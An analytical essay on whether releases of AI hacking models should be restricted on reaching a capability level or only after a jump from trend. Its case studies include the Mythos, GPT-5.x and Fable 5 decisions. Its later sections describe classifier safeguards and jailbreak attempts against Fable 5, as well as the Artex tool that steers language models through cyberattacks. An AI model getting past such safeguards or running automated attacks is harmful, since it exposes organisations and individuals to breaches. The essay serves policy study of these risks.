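Tests on real systems can fill some of the gaps that ranges leave. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real products, and AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own cloud research platform. They found several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Nobody had planted that mistake, so this is good evidence that the models' skills carry over to real systems. However, AISI's own engineers and security staff ran the search, so it doesn't show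 that a model could have attacked the platform alone.

Records of actual attacks provide another check on the test results. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. This could mean that the test results exaggerate the danger, that safeguards and restrictions are working, or that attackers need time to adopt new tools. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, still thought incidents could rise sharply within months. He was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, rather than that AI had invented new kinds of attack.

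If Horne is right, much of the early harm could fall on poorly defended organisations, and a model could cause it without being able to defeat a hardened network. Mythos Preview had reached a dangerous level by April for a company whose network is as weak as The Last Ones and whose attacker already has a foothold.

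## Why would restrictions need a sudden jump?

Hardly anyone has argued outright that a developer should release a dangerous hacking model because progress towards it was smooth. OpenAI's March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* states the idea behind the jump view most clearly, although it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any mental task, rather than hacking. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated early systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The post gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily better systems. It argues that releasing each one gives society time to adapt and lets the company learn how to make the next one safe.

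This principle is narrower than the jump view. "Outsized" caution means restricting a model that isn't yet dangerous, and a developer can give that up while still restricting a model that has reached L. The same post says that OpenAI may limit a model to trusted users if its risks become unacceptable. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy research lead, also disputed the history, saying that none of the caution over GPT-2 came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

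Newport and Marcus only imply the jump view, by treating modest progress as a reason not to panic. Neither gives a general argument for requiring a jump, but they could use at least four.

### No disaster so far

1. Earlier models that anyone could use, such as Claude Opus 4.6, could already find and exploit flaws.
2. No disaster followed their release.
3. The new model is only slightly better.
4. Releasing it would therefore add little risk.

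Newport compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and concluded there was no evidence yet that Mythos had "significantly changed this reality". Others pointed to the lack of a disaster, which Newport didn't mention. In June, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that "the world has not ended". Epoch AI described sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 had launched without a catastrophe.

This is a reasonable argument about any one release. Months of public use test a model in ways no benchmark can. If a model that scores 99 has done little harm, one that scores 101 probably won't do much more.

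But the same reasoning applies to the next model, and the one after that. Suppose each release adds 2 points and the developer compares each model only with the one before. After ten releases the latest model is 20 points better, but no single comparison gave anyone a reason to stop. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) call this shifting baseline syndrome, in which people discount huge changes that arrive in small steps. They thought Mythos Preview was "a real but incremental step", but added that even if last year's models could have found the same flaws, models from five years ago could not.

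Schneier agrees with the critics' description of the model but not with their conclusion. In an interview titled *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, he said that, on the evidence so far, the model "might not be" a step change. He still expected AI to transform hacking, whichever model was responsible.

A small improvement can also change what people do with a model. Zvi liked a comparison from the newsletter *Understanding AI*, in which Opus is a butter knife and Mythos a steak knife. You could do every job with the butter knife, but there are some you wouldn't use it for.

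The lack of a disaster is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because the public never had unrestricted access to it, and Anthropic added safeguards when it released a model of the same class in June. Earlier AI tools were not harmless either. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that on 11 May, Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale.

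### Known attacks at a lower price

Some critics accept that Mythos Preview made a difference but think it only made existing attacks cheaper. James Lewis argued in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, where he is a fellow, that the leading cyber powers had probably had similar capabilities for years, at a higher cost. The best criminal groups were already skilled enough too. Lewis expected better tools to add little to the damage these attackers do, because they already succeed so often. He thought the tools would mainly help weaker states and criminals who lacked the staff to do this work themselves.

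That is a good argument against the fear that Mythos Preview would give Russia or China a power they lacked. It's much less reassuring about crime. Lewis himself predicted a surge in crime because more criminals would be able to exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them, though he didn't consider this an existential threat.

A fall in cost can matter as much as a new kind of attack because criminals attack only when they expect to profit. Suppose an attempt to break into a certain kind of company succeeds one time in five and a success earns $50,000, so that an attempt earns $10,000 on average. If each attempt takes $20,000 of skilled labour, criminals would lose money and would leave these companies alone. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, they would make an average profit of $5,000 per attempt, and every company of this kind would become worth attacking.

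Nothing about the attack is new, and its cost may have fallen smoothly for years. But the number of attacks rises sharply once the cost drops below $10,000. Someone who looked only for new abilities or a break in the cost trend could miss the increase.

Lewis reasons similarly. Criminals prefer targets that are easy to hack and pay well, such as healthcare, and cheaper attacks make more targets worthwhile. He was most worried about banks, which have so far protected themselves better than most. He also expected a temporary shortage of skilled criminals to slow the growth in attacks, but a model that needs less skill to use would ease that shortage. A vulnerability researcher with early access told Insurance Journal that Mythos Preview could find more than earlier models "with a weaker prompt".

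### Can defenders keep up with a smooth trend?

1. Developers restrict a model to give defenders time to prepare.
2. If ability rises smoothly, defenders can see what is coming, so they already have that time.
3. A sudden break takes the time away.
4. Developers should therefore restrict a model only after a break.

I think this is the best argument for the jump view, because it starts from what a restriction is for.

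It also fits Robert Trager's view of OpenAI's approach. Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual release works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time.

But people can foresee a trend and still fail to keep up with it. If a river rises a metre a year and a town can raise its flood wall by only half a metre a year, the town will eventually flood, even though it could predict when.

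Defenders were already falling behind before the surge in AI-found flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covered 13,000 organisations. These organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

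Security Point Break (2026) reports from the same study that organisations fixed about 30% more instances of flaws in 2025 than the year before, but the number of instances rose faster, by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

Attackers move much faster. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Verizon and Rapid7 studied different sets of flaws, but this doesn't easily explain a gap as large as that between a week and 43 days.

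The Verizon figures predate Mythos Preview, which weakens one possible reply from someone who holds the jump view, that defenders struggled in 2026 because the model was a break. Defenders also had some warning. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), which collected names for the flood of flaws, found that security insiders had been talking about a "Vulnpocalypse" for months before April. The researcher who told Insurance Journal that the ability was old said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with for months if not years". That supports Newport's claim that Mythos Preview wasn't new, but it also means defenders had not kept up with the older models.

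### How far fixes lag behind AI-found flaws

Anthropic publishes a dashboard with a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures below come from a copy posted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
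| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532 more. Reports therefore arrived more than six times as fast as fixes, and the backlog tripled. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed

(4,458 / 532) × 164 days ≈ 1,374 days,

or nearly four years, to clear it. A patch also protects nobody until users install it.

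The backlog probably overstates the danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some will be wrong. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had added 11,813 entries to its public ledger of individual findings since September but marked only 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck says Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so it is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that none of these counts include flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products.

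Large companies have adapted faster than volunteers. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security release averaged about 100 advisories before June and contained 1,415 in October. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos found. But several large organisations had outages in November, which suggested that rushed patches were breaking things. Some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes, according to an Anthropic update quoted by longform.social.

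AI can write patches as well as find flaws, which might eventually close the gap. For now, the title of a podcast interview with the co-author of a study on the subject, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), suggests that people still need to check them. Some systems are hard to patch at all. Schneier and Raghavan point to industrial equipment and household devices, which owners rarely update, and expect perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" before defences catch up.

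The best evidence for the jump view is that harm has grown more slowly than the number of published flaws. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, but additions to the US list of exploited flaws rose only 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Rapid7 saw AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

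These figures suggest that an unpatched flaw is usually not a disaster. They don't show that defenders can keep pace, and a 37% rise is still a lot. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research unit, expect the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If they are right, the backlog is temporary, but a temporary backlog is still a good reason for a temporary restriction, even if everyone saw it coming.

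### A break is easier to observe than a danger level

1. A developer should base a restriction on something that outsiders can check.
2. Nobody knows which score is dangerous.
3. Anyone who has the scores can measure a break from the trend.
4. Developers should therefore restrict models that break from the trend.

Newport comes close to the opening premise when he says people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone has verified them independently. He doesn't propose a trend line as the remedy, but that would be a natural next step, and it is attractive because the written thresholds described earlier are vague.

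However, a break in a score is no more closely tied to harm than the score itself, since a model can jump and still be far below L. A developer also can't tell from the size of a break whether it matters. A seven-month jump that cuts defenders' warning from 60 months to 53 gives them little reason to worry, but one that cuts it from 10 months to 3 may put them in serious trouble. To tell these cases apart, someone has to estimate L, which the jump test was supposed to make unnecessary.

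Nor is a break as easy to observe as it sounds, given how wide Epoch AI's range was for Mythos Preview's lead.

### What restrictions cost

1. Restricting a model takes a useful tool away from defenders and can make later warnings less credible.
2. Once a trend passes L, every new model on it meets the level test, so developers would keep paying these costs.
3. Sharp breaks are rare.
4. Developers should therefore save restrictions for sharp breaks.

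Restrictions hurt defenders. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that the about 50 organisations with access could not replace the expertise of a whole research community. Most were large vendors of popular software, the kind best represented in AI models' training data. Specialists in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems had no access. Schneier and Lie thought Mythos Preview would probably be weaker on software in those fields by itself, but that an attacker who knew the field could make up the difference.

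People may also ignore a warning that matters if they hear every few months that a model is too dangerous to release and then see it go on sale. Marcus described a routine of "scare, hype, release" going back to GPT-2, whose dangers many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated.

But the harm to defenders doesn't depend on how the ability arose. A hospital's security team loses as much when a developer withholds a model that is on trend as when it withholds one that is seven months ahead. That harm is a reason to set L high or give more defenders access, rather than to look for a jump. Schneier and Lie wanted wider access for researchers but still called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness".

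Requiring a jump could make the credibility problem worse, since a company would have to announce a leap whenever it wanted to restrict a model. Anthropic announced "a leap" in April, and its critics attacked that claim. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, praised the company's restraint but quoted a friend's view that outsiders could not separate real concern from marketing. He proposed government oversight, which would help whether the company's claim was about a level or a trend.

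Demanding too much evidence also has a drawback. Nolan reports that Brundage feared OpenAI's account of GPT-2 set a burden of proof that would require staff to have "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting. Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

The point about frequency is harder to answer. A level rule with a fixed L would eventually cover every new model, including models that defenders had long known how to handle. That is a good reason to review L as defences improve, but it doesn't justify releasing the first model that reaches L.

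## Why might reaching a level be enough?

The level view rests on the claim that what an attacker can do with a model depends on the model's ability, however the developer arrived at it. Suppose the danger level is 100 and two companies release models on the same day, both scoring 101. One company's previous model scored 99 and the other's scored 70. An attacker could use either new model to break into the same systems at the same cost. So if the model that jumped from 70 is too dangerous to release without safeguards, the one that rose from 99 is too.

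History does affect how well defenders have prepared, as someone who holds the jump view could point out, but the two models in the example face the same defenders. Where preparation differs, a developer can assess it directly, for example by checking how quickly organisations install fixes, instead of guessing from a trend line. More precisely, then, models of equal ability call for equal care if they face the same defences and the same people can use them. A model that anyone can download is riskier than an identical one that only vetted security staff can use.

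A forum post from the spring, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, made the case for restriction depend on whether Mythos Preview was significantly better than existing models. On the level view, older models probably needed safeguards too if they could do the same things.

### Smooth progress, sudden harm

Philip Fox argued that Mythos Preview illustrated a "dangerous threshold effect". In his account, the risk had been building for years while people either ignored it or gave a reply that sounded defensible until it suddenly didn't, which was that the results were only benchmarks and nobody had seen real-world harm.

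As it stands, this argument could support a warning about almost any harm that hasn't happened yet. Fox doesn't explain why harm from hacking models would come suddenly, but the structure of an attack gives a reason. An attacker typically has to find an exposed system, get in, steal login details, move to other machines and copy the data out. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* had concluded by 2020 that AI could, in theory, help at every stage of an attack, and thought Mythos Preview made that conclusion "far more robust".

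If an attack requires a model to complete 20 steps, and the model succeeds at each independently with probability q, the whole attack succeeds with probability q²⁰.

| Success per step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

If the success rate per step starts at 50% and rises by 2 points a month, it reaches 80% after 15 months, when only about one attack in a hundred succeeds. Nine months later it reaches 98%, and two attacks in three succeed. Successful attacks become more than five times as common in the last four of those months, as the rate per step rises from 90% to 98%. The rate per step stays on its trend line throughout, so a jump test that used it would put every model at zero months ahead of the trend.

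A critic could say that the jump test should count complete attacks instead. The test would then detect a break, but only after attacks had started to work, because the trend would be almost flat at zero until then.

Results on AISI's Zero Energy range roughly fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while the two Astra models solved it in every completed run.

### When the steps depend on one another

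In real attacks the steps aren't independent, and this can make the threshold much gentler or much sharper.

Suppose that half of all networks are so neglected that the model completes every step, while on the other half it completes 80% of steps. Its average is still 90%, but it now completes 51% of attacks rather than 12%. If its success rate on the better-defended networks rises to 96%, its average becomes 98% and it completes 72% of attacks. When all networks were equally hard, the same rise in the average took completed attacks from 12% to 67%. Much of the harm therefore comes before the improvement, and it falls on the neglected networks.

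A single hard step has the opposite effect, and a model can become dangerous by mastering it. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at 19 steps but only 2% of the time at the other, it completes fewer than 2% of attacks. Raising its success rate at that step to 90% lets it complete 74% of attacks, although its average success rate over all 20 steps rises only from 94% to 99%.

Models can also retry failed steps. A model that fails one step in ten, but gets a second, equally good try at each, fails only one step in a hundred and completes 82% of 20-step attacks. A tester who allowed only one try per step would have estimated 12%. However, retrying gives defenders more chances to notice the attack.

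Defenders have other advantages that a test may leave out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including that defenders can observe their own networks and that attackers must get through every defence. If extra layers of defence double the length of an attack from 20 steps to 40, a model that succeeds at 98% of steps completes 45% of attacks instead of 67%. But a model that succeeds at 99% of steps still completes 67% of the longer attacks, so halving the failure rate cancels out doubling the steps. Strong defences are therefore a reason to set L higher, and models will take longer to reach it, but they don't remove the threshold.

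### How small releases pass a jump test

A developer can go far past a dangerous level without failing a jump test. Suppose the trend is 2 points a month and the jump threshold J is 6 months, so a model fails if it scores more than 12 points above its prediction. A developer starts releasing a model every month, each 5 points better than the last. If an assessor predicts each score by adding 2 points to the previous model's score, every model scores 3 points above its prediction and passes.

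Every release beats its prediction by 3 points, which is a lead of one and a half months, so every release passes. After eight months the company's models have gained 40 points, where the original trend predicted 16. The eighth model is

(40 − 16) / 2 = 12 months

ahead of the original trend. If the company had kept the first seven models private and released only the eighth, it would have failed the test by a wide margin. The result depends on the release schedule, although the public ends up with the same model either way.

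Updating the slope makes this worse. Once the assessor redraws the trend line to show scores rising by 5 points a month, the later models are zero months ahead of it. The company could be acting in good faith, since OpenAI recommends frequent, small releases to give society time to adapt. If the trend covers every laboratory, rivals' releases reset it too.

The assessor could keep the original trend line instead of redrawing it after each release. The company would then fail at its fifth release, which is 7.5 months ahead of the line. But the line rises by 24 points a year, so in three years the highest permitted score would be 72 points above today's. That makes sense only if defences improve just as quickly.

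Unlike a jump test, a level test still works if a company improves its models in small steps, because the first model to reach level L needs safeguards however small the last step was. The company could still try to pass by testing its model under conditions that hide its ability, but a jump test has the same weakness.

### Acting on a model that might be on trend

Some critics of the Mythos announcement said that earlier models had achieved similar things around December. Fox called this "shifting goalposts". He argued that the field must be moving fast if people regard an ability as old because another model had it four months ago. His remark about how steep the trendline is rests on this reasoning.

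Fox acknowledged that he was not a cybersecurity expert and relied partly on the concern that AISI and the chair of the US Federal Reserve had expressed. He also doubted that a company would spend over $1 billion on a model and then give up the revenue just for publicity. That is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but it could still have misjudged what its model can do.

Rob Wiblin revised his case more under criticism. In April, 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) presented Anthropic's findings to a general audience, including the company's statement that the model wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Another forum post, *Against credulous AI hype*, complained that Wiblin had mostly restated a company's advertising without analysing it. Wiblin later gave a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities. He also withdrew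 his description of it as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He noted that only the best state hackers had ever broken into iPhones remotely, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that Mythos Preview could chain enough flaws together to break into every major system.

Wiblin still thought a major response was necessary, whether or not the model was ahead of its rivals. He reasoned that if GPT-5.5 was equally good, the ability was spreading faster and the response should be stronger.

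Wiblin's argument can be refuted, even though he would worry whether or not Mythos Preview was exceptional. Evidence that the model's absolute ability was low would count against him, and he weakened his claim when he looked at that evidence again.

He also noted that security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. He roughly estimated that fixes ran at about 25 a month in 2025 and 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using Claude Opus 4.6. He concluded that both Mythos Preview and the software built around the models had made a large difference. Like the Glasswing counts, these figures partly reflect how hard people searched. But attackers with the same tools could have found many of the same flaws, so the figures are some evidence of danger even if Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the increase.

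The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted policymakers to treat Mythos Preview as a national security risk that required urgent action. Most of its case concerned how weak defences already were. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed fixes at least monthly. It also cites an estimate that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and then to 20 hours by April 2026. IAPS didn't rely on the level view alone, since it also described both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as jumps.

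Despite the urgency, IAPS asked mainly for better defences and monitoring rather than limits on releases. It proposed government payments to people who find flaws in open-source software, a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment, and a federal office to collect statistics on cyber incidents. People can therefore agree that a model has reached a dangerous level and still disagree about whether its developer should hold it back.

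### Who decides where the level is?

People have to choose the level L, and they will disagree about it. Jackson and colleagues suggest modelling the risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link the probabilities of related events. Test results supply some of the probabilities. This method suits hacking because it can represent attacks whose steps depend on one another.

The steep curve makes some disagreements less important than they look. In the 20-step example with independent steps, suppose one person would tolerate a model that completes 10% of attacks and another would tolerate 30%. The first would set the limit at 89% success per step, and the second at 94%. If success per step is rising by 2 points a month, models would reach the second limit only about two and a half months after the first.

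The same steepness makes measurement errors more serious. If measured success per step is 95%, give or take 3 points, the model might complete anywhere from 19% to 67% of attacks. Developers therefore have good reason to test whole attacks as well as separate skills, and to add safeguards somewhat below the level they consider dangerous.

A low limit also holds back defenders, because they need the same skills as attackers. The UK government has been using frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Martin reports that one such project, planned as a four-week pilot, expanded into live systems and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. IAPS also expects automated testing to help organisations that can't afford to hire experts to run test attacks on their networks.

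For this reason, reaching L shouldn't automatically mean that nobody gets the model. Wiblin agreed with a critic that Anthropic could probably have offered Mythos Preview widely with very strict guardrails. On the level view, care should be proportionate to the danger, so safeguards that block attacks but allow most defensive work could be enough.

### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

For much of 2026, there was little sign of the surge in attacks that people had feared. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Wiblin had suggested that safeguards might be working, criminals might be moving slowly, most breaches might still be secret, or Mythos Preview might really be far better than anything attackers had.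 Each explanation is plausible, but together they could explain away almost any quiet period, so the level view needs evidence of attacks at some point.

In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Experts had said at the start of the month that exploitation had not risen with the surge in newly found flaws. Both claims can be true because the attacks the NCSC saw used old weaknesses.

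Artex is a free program that connects to almost any language model and directs it through an attack. A Chinese security engineer released it in August for penetration testing and removed it in October after criminals misused it, but copies still circulate. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. The FBI said people with minimal technical expertise could use Artex to run complex attacks on many targets at once.

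The damage so far is real but well short of a catastrophe. The FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes attackers taking personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that an October attack disrupted the Commission's payroll and other staff systems for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, and investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data.

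The US cyber defence agency, CISA, says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools in federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. It wouldn't say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described Artex as one example of a "broader shift" towards largely automated attacks.

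People can easily blame AI for too much. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence linking Artex to the outages that hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several banks in mid-November, although the timing of the FBI's first alert made a connection seem plausible.

These attacks strongly support one part of the level view, because harm increased without any new kind of ability. Anyone waiting for a model to do something unprecedented would have missed the increase. CISA says the tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that Swiss, Italian and German agencies gave similar accounts.

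The evidence for a threshold effect is weaker. The timing fits, since attacks rose within months after a long period in which officials had seen little change, but the sudden release of Artex could also explain the rise. Models may have recently become reliable enough to complete whole attacks, or they may have been good enough for some time before somebody built a convenient tool. Researchers could test this by running Artex with models from a year earlier and counting how many attacks they complete.

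Attackers had begun using AI to cause harm before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. IAPS reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90% of an operation. In early 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. Both campaigns fit the gentler version of the threshold effect, in which attackers harm weakly defended networks first and the damage builds up gradually.

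Nobody can yet plot the curve of attacks over time, because the agencies haven't published counts. Any counts would also be unreliable. The FBI advises victims to look for the word "artex" in file names and in the labels that programs send with their web requests. Attacks using tools that leave a less obvious trace may go unnoticed. Publicity also makes victims look harder, so reports could rise faster than attacks.

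The attacks do suggest that a threshold based on hardened targets would be reached too late to help prevent the earliest harm. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A model capable of only such attacks wouldn't reach OpenAI's Critical level, though it might reach High.

The attackers mostly used models that developers had not debated restricting. The FBI examined attackers' copies of Artex and found that they most often used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which had no observable guardrails against requests framed as penetration testing.

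## How did developers decide on Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Astra?

Hacking ability was a main concern in several release decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made between February and September 2026. Their public explanations often mixed claims about level with claims about trend, so their decisions are a better guide to which test they used.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High without much of a jump

In February GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three early-warning tests: professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, attacks on real web applications, and simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

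The model barely improved on two of the tests. It only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag tasks, and it scored 90% on the web applications, up from 87%. OpenAI ran 34 web challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to be High, and it uses the web test to measure consistency, so this small gain was apparently enough to change the rating.

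Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) show a bigger gain on the simulated networks, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. The later GPT-5.4 passed only 11, and OpenAI still treated it as High.

OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but added the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious on social media, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

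In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI forecast from the trend that cyber ability would keep rising and that models would soon cross the High threshold. By the time a model may have crossed it, the safeguards were ready, and OpenAI released that model the same day it announced the rating.

### Claude Mythos Preview: withheld by choice

Anthropic cited both continuity and absolute level as reasons for withholding Mythos Preview in April. In the system card, it attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". In the Project Glasswing announcement, it wrote that AI models had "reached a level" where they could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws.

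Mythos Preview's level of capability was a more important reason for withholding it than its leap over Claude Opus 4.6. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself, and Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to stop attackers from using it. That would be a case for withholding the model even if it had improved only slightly on Opus 4.6. A large improvement alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

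Anthropic's evidence was also mostly about absolute level. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also chained several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. One outside test was less alarming, as an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

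Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although its formal policy didn't require this. In its assessment under that policy, the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment included a trend test for automated AI research, and Anthropic found that its models had improved faster than the earlier trend. It then interviewed the staff responsible, who traced the gains to human research. Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times that uplift to double the pace of progress. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, so the only jump it formally measured led to no restriction. Anthropic didn't publish a comparable measurement of the trend in hacking.

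Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview for cybersecurity only. It monitored them for misuse but didn't block their requests, because defenders often need the same help as attackers. Partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

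From the start, Anthropic said it wanted to release models of this class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

### GPT-5.5: released sixteen days later

On 23 April, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release, although AISI judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI rated it High but not Critical. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, GPT-5.5 searched widely used, hardened software for days at a time and found promising crashes, but it never turned them into a full working exploit. It was weakest at judging which crashes were worth pursuing.

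The companies may have acted differently for two reasons. Mythos Preview may have been more dangerous, since Anthropic reported working exploits for major systems and the model produced far more complete exploits than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. OpenAI was also better prepared because it had run safeguards for High models since February, whereas Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. The public evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

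In July, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, which includes Sol. The company called these models a "meaningful step up" in hacking ability, but the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still rated them High. They could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but in tests they could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target on their own.

### Claude Fable 5: equal ability, new safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic told partners that Mythos 5 would mostly be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, Mythos Preview". Anthropic had therefore publicly released a model at least as capable as the one it had withheld two months earlier.

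The safeguards had changed. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse. If they detect a request related to hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The level test depends on the ability that users can reach. As long as the classifiers work, a member of the public who asks Fable 5 for help with an attack gets help only from Opus 4.8, but anyone who gets past them can use the full model.

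Anthropic's case for the release therefore depended on how hard the classifiers were to bypass. When nobody tried to evade them, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks. Outside researchers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. It also admitted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests.

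A jump test would have treated the two models very differently. Suppose that Fable 5 would have scored exactly the same as Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in April. By June the trend line had advanced by two months, so Fable 5 was only

7 − 2 = 5 months ahead.

If J is 6 months, the jump test would restrict Mythos Preview but let Anthropic release Fable 5 without any hacking safeguards, even though an attacker would have gained the same ability from either model.

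Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company shut both models down for everyone. RANE (2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, and that the White House was worried about Chinese access. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). If RANE's account is right, the government acted because it thought the safeguards had failed on a dangerous model. The model's ability was hardly new, as Glasswing partners had been using a similarly capable model since April. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

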